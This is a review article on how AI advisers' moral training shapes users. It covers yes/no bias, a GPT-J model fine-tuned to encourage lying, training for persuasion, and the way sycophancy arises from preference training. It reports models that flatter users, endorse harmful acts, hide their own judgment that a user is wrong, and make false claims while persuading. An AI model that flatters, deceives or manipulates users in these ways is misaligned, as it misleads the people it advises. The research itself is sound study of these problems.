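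Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the possible causes of a "no" answer in ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models. A model may favour the word itself, the option printed last, or rejecting a proposal. Huang varied these independently and scored each bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Without a reasoning step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a combined bias of −0.91 towards "no", which came entirely from the word and its position. Turning on reasoning reduced the bias by 0.70.

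GPT-5.6 Luna looked nearly unbiased on the usual reversed-question test, with a score of −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model showed a bias of 0.42 towards approving whatever the question proposed. The bias towards "no" is therefore not a fixed property of chat models, and newer models were not consistently less biased. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but several clear ones with reasoning turned off.

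Most of the trouble came from forcing the models to answer in one word. When they could answer in their own words, they committed to a decision in 97.5 percent of cases, and those decisions agreed closely with ratings they gave on a scale. People who describe a problem to a chatbot usually get paragraphs in reply, so they may avoid much of this bias. But Huang showed the models both courses of action, and a user is more likely to ask only "Should I quit?" Neither Huang nor Lee and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, so their results don't establish where the biases come from.

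### What users take on with the advice

A person who follows a model's recommendation also follows the judgments it learned in training. An answer from one of the tuned kidney models, for example, reflects how 132 strangers felt about drinkers. A user might believe that past drinking should not count at all, but could not tell from the answer "Patient A" that it had counted. Since people often follow a recommendation without weighing the reasons for it, the user may never find out.

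Users can catch some biases by asking the question in reverse. If a chatbot advises against both leaving the call and staying on it, its advice is worthless. But this check reveals only inconsistency, and a model that has learned to weigh drinking heavily will choose the same patient however the user words the question. To discover that weight, the user would have to change one fact about the patients at a time, as the researchers did, and few people making a single decision will do that.

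Agreeing with a model on one dilemma is not much of a safeguard either. The self-interested and moral versions of GPT-4o gave identical verdicts on whether the car should sacrifice its passenger. But when the passengers included a family member, the self-interested version rated willingness to buy a car that saves the most lives at 20 on average, while the moral version rated it at about 66.

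## How users respond to advisers with different moral training

An AI's moral training can affect users by changing the advice they receive, and perhaps also through what they know about the training. For instance, someone who learns that a chatbot imitates criminals might ignore even its sensible advice. Three research projects have tested one or both of these effects, but only one of them clearly trained a model.

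### A model trained to encourage lying

Leib and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on moral advice and then measured how people who read the model's advice behaved when money was at stake. They first recruited 367 people to write advice for participants in the die-roll task. Some writers could earn £3 if a reader reported the roll honestly, and others could earn it if a reader reported a six. The writers were not allowed to mention numbers or reveal that they had something to gain.

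When training GPT-J on each kind of text, the researchers had to guess how much training was enough, because too little would make the model produce gibberish and too much would make it nearly repeat the human texts. They saved five versions during training and used the fourth. Coders then checked samples of the AI and human texts for coherence and clear advice. Of GPT-J's texts, 79 percent passed, a higher share than of the human texts, and the researchers kept 20 texts of each kind.

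A new group of 1,817 people did the die-roll task. About 200 of them received no advice. The rest read one text, which was either honest or dishonest and came from either GPT-J or a human. Half of these readers learned which source it was. The others learned only that the two sources were equally likely, and their results were:

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.99 | 20.7% |
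| From the AI, to be honest | 4.01 | 21.9% |
| From a human, to be honest | 3.93 | 19.3% |
| From the AI, to lie | 4.60 | 32.4% |
| From a human, to lie | 4.59 | 38.9% |

People who received no advice overstated their die rolls by about half a point on average, relative to the 3.5 expected from honest reporting. When the AI advised people to lie, the overstatement rose to 1.1 points. The AI's advice to be honest had no detectable effect, and human advice produced the same pattern.

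Telling people that an AI had written the advice to lie did not reduce its effect. Their reports averaged 4.62, compared with 4.60 among people who did not know the source. This is a limited test, because the second group knew there was an even chance that an algorithm had written the text. But people who knew that a human had written the advice to lie also reported about 4.59 on average, judging by the published coefficients. Readers who did not know the source guessed it correctly 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

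The disclosure also left out the most important fact, that the participants whose advice trained the algorithm stood to gain if readers lied. It included only the fact that the algorithm had learned from other participants' advice. The experiment therefore tests the effect of disclosing the source and the general training method, but not the training's purpose.

### Why advice to be honest changed so little

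One explanation is that people already know that honesty is right, so they learn nothing new from advice to be honest, while advice to lie gives them an excuse to take money they already wanted. Participants' answers after the task fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who had read the AI's advice to lie rated overstating a roll as more justifiable (41.4) than those with no advice did (29.4). Those who had read the AI's advice to be honest rated it 28.7, almost the same as those with no advice.

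Leib and colleagues warn that participants gave these ratings after reporting their rolls, so they may have been defending what they had just done. The answers about guilt are harder to interpret. With AI and human advice combined, average guilt was slightly higher after advice to lie (11.1 out of 100) than without advice (8.2), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An excuse should reduce guilt, but more people lied after receiving that advice, so the group's average could rise even if the advice made each liar feel less guilty.

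Advice to be honest reduced average guilt to 4.1 without reducing lying. Perhaps people who had given up money were glad to hear they had done the right thing.

A simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that reports had less room to fall than to rise. Without advice, they were 0.49 points above the honest average but 2.01 points below the maximum. A rough calculation from all the groups that read advice to be honest suggests that this advice could have lowered reports by as much as 0.24 points, about half of the overstatement. The experiment therefore shows that advice to lie had the larger effect on reports, but not that advice to be honest has no effect.

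A model may learn to encourage lying even if no one intends it to. In an additional test, 207 people wrote advice and earned exactly what their readers earned, and the researchers trained GPT-J on that advice. This setup is closer to how a company might train an adviser to raise its customers' earnings without thinking about honesty. Reports were again higher than without advice, though the increase from the AI's advice narrowly missed significance when readers did not know the source.

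### Newer chatbots

GPT-J, released in 2021, was designed to continue text rather than hold a conversation. A newer chatbot can answer objections and give many more reasons, but this doesn't always change behaviour. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 had no reliable effect on donations, although it wrote far more than human advisers (an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5) and justified its recommendations far more often. But it wasn't instructed to favour generosity or selfishness, so the result doesn't show what a newer model could do if it were made to favour either one.

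Other recent studies suggest that the source of advice sometimes matters. In *Chatbot or humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026), cited by Maier and colleagues, human advice led to more prosocial behaviour in economic games than AI advice did. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) examined how other people react to someone who has acted selfishly on advice. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human affected how people assigned responsibility, but not how much they paid to punish the selfish person.

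### An algorithm modelled on criminals

Disclosure might work better if it gave people a clear reason to distrust the training. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Zombies in the Loop?* by describing an algorithm to people and saying whose moral judgments it imitated. They did not build the algorithm, so its training existed only in the description.

Their three experiments, run in March 2021, included 1,593 US residents who had correctly answered a comprehension question. Participants imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger as a recruiter filling a job, a health official with one place on a kidney waiting list, or a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid. The recruiter, for example, considered the stranger better suited to the job but felt an obligation to the friend.

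An adviser then told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. Participants answered on a scale from 0 (the friend) to 100 (the stranger), knowing that nobody would find out whether they had followed the advice. The table shows how far answers differed between the two kinds of advice, and how many people favoured the friend:

| Adviser | Difference in points | Favoured the friend when told it was unacceptable | Favoured the friend when told it was acceptable |
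|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 12.8 | 20% | 34% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 11.0 | 21% | 32% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 17.5 | 15% | 36% |
| Impartial human | 16.0 | 23% | 43% |
| Human convicted of a crime | 1.6 | 28% | 27% |

In the first experiment, the algorithm that imitated impartial people influenced participants about as much as an impartial human did. In the second, the researchers told participants that nobody knew what the algorithm based its advice on, and this made no reliable difference. In the third, participants ignored the human convict but followed the algorithm that imitated convicts.

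Learning about the convicts therefore did not measurably reduce acceptance of the algorithm's advice. A rough comparison with the algorithm that imitated impartial people suggests that the convict description could have reduced the advice's influence by up to 5 points or increased it by up to 14. The result is less certain for the algorithm with an unknown basis, where saying nothing about its training could have removed most of its influence or increased it by about 8 points.

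Krügel and colleagues tested everyone advised by the algorithm before anyone advised by the human convict, instead of assigning people to the two at random, which weakens the comparison. About 40 percent of the algorithm group were men, compared with 63 percent of the convict group. The difference in influence remained large after the researchers adjusted for gender, age and attitudes, but the groups may have differed in other ways. None of the three experiments included a group without advice, so they can't show whether approval or disapproval of favouring the friend moved people more.

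Krügel and colleagues give much the same explanation as in their later trolley experiments for why people followed an algorithm they knew nothing about. They add that people who want relief from a difficult choice may assume that the algorithm is trustworthy. This does not fully explain the third experiment, in which people ignored a human convict's advice even though it offered the same relief.

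Participants may instead have judged the convict as a person. An algorithm that copies criminals has not committed a crime, and people may assume that its developers checked that it worked. This would match the investment experiment on betrayal, in which a selfish motive put people off a human adviser but not an algorithm.

Most participants also believed that the advice had not affected them. About a quarter of those advised by an algorithm said they would have judged differently without the advice, but more than half thought that most other participants would have. People who think advice doesn't affect them have little reason to check how the adviser was trained.

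### Measuring duties and consequences separately

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, studied longer conversations. They set up one version of GPT-4o to argue from duties and another to argue from consequences. They say they "programmed" both through OpenAI's developer interface, and they report that each gave the intended kind of answer in a separate test.

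That description fits either a system instruction or fine-tuning, because developers can do both through the same interface. The experiments therefore show how people respond to a chatbot that consistently argues from one moral principle, but they are not clear evidence about fine-tuning.

In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, someone who accepts killing one person to save five may care a great deal about saving lives or may simply not mind killing. Process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski introduced to this field in 2013, separates these two possibilities. It uses two kinds of dilemma:

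- In ten incongruent dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better overall result. Utilitarian reasoning favours the act, and deontological reasoning forbids it.
- In ten congruent dilemmas, a similar act does more harm than good, so both kinds of reasoning reject it. For example, smothering the crying baby might save the people in hiding from losing their food, rather than from being killed.

Suppose a person follows utilitarian reasoning with probability U. When they don't, they follow deontological reasoning with probability D. If neither guides them, they accept the harm. Then:

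share of congruent harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of incongruent harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives U, and the second then gives D:

U = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

D = share of incongruent harms rejected ÷ (1 − U)

Suppose Anna and Ben each reject six of the ten incongruent harms. An ordinary test would give them the same score. But if Anna also rejects all ten congruent harms, her U is 0.4 and her D is 1. If Ben rejects only seven, his U is 0.1 and his D is about 0.67. Anna cares more than Ben about both consequences and rules, but the two concerns conflict in the incongruent cases.

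The method cannot calculate D for anyone who gives the utilitarian answer every time, because U is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded one such person from their first experiment and four from their second.

### Twenty dilemmas with GPT-4o

In the first experiment, 124 participants judged all 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with their assigned model, averaging about two and a half exchanges, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas a third time, alone.

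The scores below are standardised, so 0 is about the average across the whole experiment:

| Model and inclination | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based model, deontological score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Duty-based model, utilitarian score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based model, deontological score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Consequence-based model, utilitarian score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

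Each model strengthened the inclination it argued for but did not reliably change the other. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological inclination and 0.98 in utilitarian inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

The consequence-based model was as persuasive as the duty-based model, although people in other experiments say they trust utilitarian advisers less. The consequence-based model raised the utilitarian score by 0.84, and the duty-based model raised the deontological score by 0.83.

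Lyu and colleagues describe the later decline as slight, but the difference between the groups shrank by about 40 percent for deontological inclination and 25 percent for utilitarian inclination. They also suggest that the utilitarian effect lasts longer, because only the fall in the deontological score was statistically significant. That is weak evidence, since the scores fell by similar amounts (0.16 and 0.23) and they did not report a direct test of whether one fell more than the other.

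They interpret the lasting effect as a sign that people accepted the models' arguments, but it could also be a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. After a chatbot has argued from the same principle through 20 dilemmas, its position is easy to recognise. When participants saw the same dilemmas again two weeks later, some may have remembered their previous answers and tried to be consistent. Testing them on new dilemmas would show whether they had adopted a principle or only learned a set of answers.

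The first experiment also had no group that talked to an ordinary version of GPT-4o, so it can't show how much each model's moral set-up added to the effect of talking to a standard chatbot. Any long discussion might change people's judgments, and ordinary GPT-4o might already push them towards one side. Discussion alone can't explain the difference between the two models' effects, though, because both groups discussed the same dilemmas.

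### From dilemmas to policies

The second experiment added a control group, but that group judged the dilemmas without any AI, so this gap remained. The 274 American participants judged each dilemma once, either alone or after talking to one of the two models. Compared with the control group, the consequence-based model raised utilitarian scores by 0.67 standard deviations. The duty-based model raised deontological scores by 0.77 and lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75, which it had not done in the first experiment.

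Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the models had not been asked to discuss, including abortion freedom, mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Lyu and colleagues found that the duty-based model strengthened participants' deontological inclinations, which in turn lowered their agreement with ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such indirect effect of the consequence-based model through utilitarian inclinations.

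An indirect effect is the product of two estimates. For example, the duty-based model raised the average deontological score by 0.63 compared with the control group. The published figures imply that each additional point on that score was associated with about 0.8 points less agreement with abortion freedom on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives the reported effect of −0.52.

The first estimate comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation. People with high deontological scores might oppose abortion for religious reasons, for instance, and a conversation with GPT-4o would not necessarily give anyone those reasons. An indirect effect can also be statistically significant even when average agreement does not differ between the groups. The evidence that the model changed people's political views is therefore much weaker than the evidence from the dilemmas that it changed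 their moral judgments.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that deontological thinking makes people wary of approving a change that might violate a moral rule, while rejecting it feels like doing nothing. That would explain why the effect appeared for both abortion freedom and the death penalty, which tend to appeal to different political groups. But they presented every policy as new, so a general tendency to answer "no" could produce the same pattern. Asking some participants about repealing an existing policy would distinguish the two explanations.

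### Comparing disclosure with content

The three projects used different scales, but their results can be compared by dividing the gap between opposite kinds of AI advice by how much people's answers normally vary. The figures for the first two projects are rough calculations from published results:

| Project | How the researchers set the AI's morality | Gap between opposite kinds of advice, in standard deviations |
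|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 0.39 |
| Krügel and colleagues, impartial people | Description | 0.40 |
| Krügel and colleagues, unknown basis | Description | 0.35 |
| Krügel and colleagues, convicted criminals | Description | 0.59 |
| Lyu and colleagues, just after discussion | "Programmed", by instruction or training | 0.90 and 0.98 |

The content of the advice mattered in every case. The gaps in the last row may be larger partly because Lyu and colleagues calculated each score from 20 answers, while the other projects used one. Combining many answers reduces random variation, which makes the same change in opinion look larger on this scale. The larger gaps therefore don't necessarily mean that conversation persuades people more than a short text does.

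By contrast, telling people about their adviser made little measurable difference in the two projects that tested it. People followed advice from a named AI about as much as advice from an unnamed source, and an algorithm that imitated convicts influenced people at least as much as one that imitated impartial people. Lyu and colleagues did not vary what participants knew about the models. None of the three projects told people outright that someone had trained an adviser to push them in a particular direction, so such a warning might still help.

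The evidence that advice works better when it suits self-interest comes mainly from the die-roll task. Selfish advice also moved people further than altruistic advice in the laptop and car dilemmas that Landes and colleagues used. But in both cases, people's starting answers left more room to move toward selfishness than away from it. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, neither side offered participants any personal gain, and the two models were equally persuasive. That fits an effect of self-interest, but the starting scores were also nearly equal, so the room people had to move in each direction could explain the result just as well. A die-roll game in which most people already lie would help settle the question, because advice to be honest would have more lying to reduce.

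## Training for persuasion and for agreement

Developers can also train how a model argues or how it treats the user, without giving it a moral doctrine. Suppose two versions of a chatbot would both tell a neutral party that the laptop seller should keep the promise. One, trained to persuade, may convince more sellers to keep it. The other, trained to please, may tell a seller who wants the $300 that selling online is understandable, and that seller may then break the promise with a clearer conscience.

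### Training on persuasive arguments

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested how much each stage of training adds to a model's persuasiveness. The 835 US participants read short texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and keeping the penny in circulation. They rated their agreement with a statement before and after reading each text.

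Each participant read texts from one of five sources. Three were successive versions of Llama 3.1, a small open model. The researchers trained it first on conspiracy websites, then on persuasive arguments, and finally by preference optimisation. The last stage used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other. The other two sources were GPT-4, instructed to persuade, and a neutral text. All the models tailored their texts to the reader's profile.

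| Source of the texts | Participants | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Llama, trained on conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, then preference optimisation | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments produced a modest increase in attitude change of 0.30 standard deviations over the preceding stage. Preference optimisation added no measurable gain (0.03 standard deviations), and GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did.

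The gain from training on persuasive arguments was measured against a model trained on conspiracy websites. The experiment didn't include an ordinary version of Llama, so it doesn't show how much the same training would add to a normal chatbot. The result for preference optimisation is also imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that it could have added up to 0.06 points, compared with 0.076 in the previous stage. Preference optimisation also reused the arguments from that stage, so the model had little new to learn.

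The GPT-4 result is the least secure. Dalmiere and colleagues subtracted each person's first answer from their second, so movements in opposite directions cancel out in the average. In their follow-up analysis, GPT-4 was also 0.127 points above the neutral text for people with a typical starting attitude, which is hard to reconcile with nearly identical averages.

### Training, instructions and model size

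In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

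Larger models were slightly more persuasive. Using ten times as much computing power in pretraining added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart.

The researchers also tried two ways of training for persuasion. First, they fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Second, they trained a separate reward model to predict how far each possible reply would change the user's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This second method does not change the chatbot's own parameters.

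| What changed | Extra persuasion, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not reliable | +4.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | −16 for GPT-4o from March 2025 |

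The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for choosing among them to matter.

Models persuaded people mainly by giving them more information. They were most persuasive when instructed to focus on facts and evidence, and conversations with more checkable claims changed minds more. Many of those claims were wrong. Under that instruction, only 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

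These results seem to contradict those of Dalmiere and colleagues, who found a benefit from fine-tuning on persuasive text and none from training on preferences. The first difference may arise because Hackenburg and colleagues began with models already trained for conversation, which had less to gain from imitating good examples. The second may arise because they trained their reward model on 56,283 new conversations. Neither study shows that one method is better in general.

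Both studies are about political opinions, not personal moral choices, and nobody had to act on what they said. Some of the issues have a moral side, but a debate about fossil fuels gives a model far more facts to cite than a promise to an uncle does. Models told to use moral reframing, which means presenting a position in terms of the listener's own moral values, were less persuasive than models simply told to be persuasive. People also often accept moral recommendations that come without any justification, so better arguments may make less difference in moral decisions. But a chatbot can always supply convenient claims about a user's situation, and some participants in the laptop experiments did not challenge such a claim.

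### When a chatbot takes the user's side

A persuasive model moves users towards its own conclusion, while a sycophantic model adopts the conclusion they already hold. Researchers can't detect the influence of sycophancy by measuring how far people move from their first answer, so they have to examine whether agreement makes people more certain and how it affects what they intend to do.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' conduct. They report that the models did so 49 percent more often than humans. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because it is the average of the gaps they found in three sets of texts:

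- On everyday requests for advice, humans endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.
- On statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

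The rates for everyday advice and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear side. For everyday advice, that left about 885 of 3,027 replies for a typical model. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the models had to answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict. Huang's tests of "yes" and "no" answers showed that such a format can distort moral judgments. Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, so the exact rates are out of date.

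A model can also side with a user it judges to be in the wrong. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of Reddit posts with their replies to the writers. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model judged a writer to be in the wrong, its reply often left that judgment out.

### What agreement does to users

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the first two, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers condemned them, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers used a system instruction, rather than training, to have the model treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

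Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after disapproval, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
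| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read disapproving replies, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approving ones. One reason may be that approving replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

People trusted both the ability and the morals of the approving model 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Some called it objective or fair even though it had only repeated their own view.

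In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. These participants rated the reply as better and its author as more trustworthy, but approval affected their judgments about as much as it affected those of participants who thought an AI had written it. Experiments on moral advice show the same gap between ratings and influence.

The main weakness is that no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, but without a neutral group, nobody can tell how far approval raised people's certainty and how far disapproval lowered it. In the third experiment, the disapproving model's replies were also no more honest than the approving model's, because its instruction fixed the verdict before the participant had described anything. Some of the participants who received disapproval may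 have been right and had little to apologise for. The ratings also record only what people intended to do, not whether they later made up with anyone.

### Training a model to be warm

Developers may make a model more agreeable when they only meant to make it friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, including GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real chats in a warmer style without changing their content. They then fine-tuned the models on the warmer replies and asked them questions with known answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

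The warm models gave more wrong answers than the originals. The size of the increase depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user added to the question | Increase in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The researchers repeated the training on three of the models with cold, concise rewrites of the same chats. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer relying on those tests could easily miss the change. A system instruction to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

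No users took part in the study, and the main tests covered facts, not moral questions. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that the warm models also endorsed users too readily when giving personal advice. The findings plausibly extend to moral choices because the models erred most when a user was sad or already had a view, and both are often true of people who ask for help with a moral problem.

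Warmth training probably affects users more through what the model tells them than through its tone. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine, which had no reliable effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. A friendly manner may therefore do little harm by itself, but training a model to have one can make it agree with users more.

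### The feedback loop between ratings and training

If people prefer replies that agree with them, training on their preferences can produce a model that agrees more. The loop has four steps:

1. Users or paid raters compare replies and more often pick the one that agrees with the user.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices, so it learns to score agreement highly.
3. They train the chatbot to write replies that score well.
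4. Users like the more agreeable chatbot, and their ratings become data for the next round.

The third step can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly assume that

chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose raters pick the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time. The formula then gives agreement a reward advantage of about 0.405. In a standard form of preference training, the chatbot's odds of agreeing are multiplied by

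e^(reward advantage ÷ β)

where β controls how closely the chatbot must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6. A chatbot that used to agree half the time would now agree 88 percent of the time, although the raters' preference was only 60 to 40. These numbers are only for illustration.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this step mathematically. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the most common name for preference training with a reward model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises its main condition: agreement increases if, among the replies the chatbot would already give, those that endorse the user's view tend to earn a higher reward. It also cites an analysis of existing preference data in which raters were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views.

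Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested the first step with a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the model. A system instruction told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, another to be mildly agreeable, and a third to be strongly agreeable. The fourth had no such instruction.

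Participants rated the accurate version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the ordinary one (3.73 against 4.26). But they changed their opinions in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, whichever version they talked to. A developer who looked only at the ratings would conclude that the accurate version was worse.

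Neither agreeable version scored reliably higher than the ordinary one, which already sided with users' stated views in 72 to 80 percent of cases on standard tests, where 50 percent would be neutral. The loop may therefore weaken once a model is agreeable enough. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so participants may have disliked the accurate version's tone when it disagreed.

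### Does preference training cause most of it?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the third step by measuring sycophancy after each stage of training. They could do this only for models whose developers had released every intermediate version, and chose three small ones. The table gives the results for personal advice and other social questions, as the average percentage of replies that flattered the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted a questionable premise:

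| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Almost all of the increase came from supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. Across this and two other tests, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On factual questions, the models abandoned correct answers under pressure most often before any fine-tuning.

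This is good evidence that preference training isn't the main source of sycophancy in these three models, but it doesn't rule out the loop elsewhere. Larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations, so the small models may have inherited its effects. For all three models, the replies that raters or other judges preferred also showed more signs of sycophancy than the ones they rejected, so there was pressure toward sycophancy even where its effect was small. None of the three pipelines repeatedly retrained a chatbot on ratings from its own users, which is where the fourth step would matter.

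### Attempts to reduce sycophancy

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because it had made the model more sycophantic. Ibrahim and colleagues cite this as a sign that sycophancy already affects products. Withdrawing the update restored the previous model, but Cheng and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o from before the update was also sycophantic.

Models released since then still have the problem. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra, in multi-turn conversations. With an ordinary system instruction, their failure rates on the sycophancy test ranged from 26.2 percent (Grok 4.6) to 64.4 percent (Gemini 3.8 Flash), and five of the eight failed about half the time or more.

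Adding an instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced these failures sharply for every model. It also made the models colder towards users, which the test counts as a separate kind of failure:

| Model | Sycophantic, ordinary instruction | Sycophantic, accuracy instruction | Too cold, ordinary instruction | Too cold, accuracy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 7.4% | 5.5% | 41.8% |
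| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

GPT-6-Astra lost less warmth than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it was also less sycophantic to begin with. In both models, cold failures rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each point that sycophantic failures fell. A developer who adds such an instruction may therefore lose users to a friendlier competitor, if those users respond as the participants in Naveed and Fain's study did.

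The instruction may also work less well on moral questions than on factual ones. Naveed and Fain gave their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts that described the same conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version told both sides that they were not at fault in 24.6 percent of pairs, and the version instructed to be accurate did so in 19.4 percent. On factual questions, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the same instruction raised final accuracy from 59.6 to 81.9 percent. An instruction to be accurate gives a model less guidance when no fact settles who was at fault.

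Researchers have also proposed changing the training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes a form of preference training that stops agreement from increasing while otherwise keeping the model as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, by choosing less sycophantic example conversations for supervised fine-tuning. If their results hold for larger models, correcting the ratings alone would leave most of the sycophancy.

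## Matching the AI to the user's own values

A chatbot can be matched to a user's values without approving of everything the user wants to do. Suppose the laptop seller cares most about loyalty but also wants the extra $100. A sycophantic chatbot would tell the seller to take the money, while one matched to the seller's values would start from loyalty and might well argue for keeping the promise. If people rely more on an AI that reasons from what they care about, matching could help them act on their values, or it could make them less critical of what they read.

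### Similar values and reliance

*More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found that participants gave higher trust scores to AI agents whose values they rated as more similar to their own. Each of the 89 participants teamed up with five agents, which varied in how similar their values were to the participant's. Because the same people gave both ratings, someone who liked an agent for another reason might have scored it higher on both.

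In the second experiment of *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) showed 116 young adults charts comparing the participants' values with those of two advisers, either both AIs or both humans. Participants imagined decisions in finance, healthcare and hiring, and preferred to seek and adopt advice from the adviser with the more similar values. When the decision depended on values rather than facts, similarity mattered less for AI advisers than for human ones. Li and Xu warn that people may be less watchful about an AI's values than about a person's. But participants knew almost nothing about the advisers except their values, which left them little else to base a choice on.

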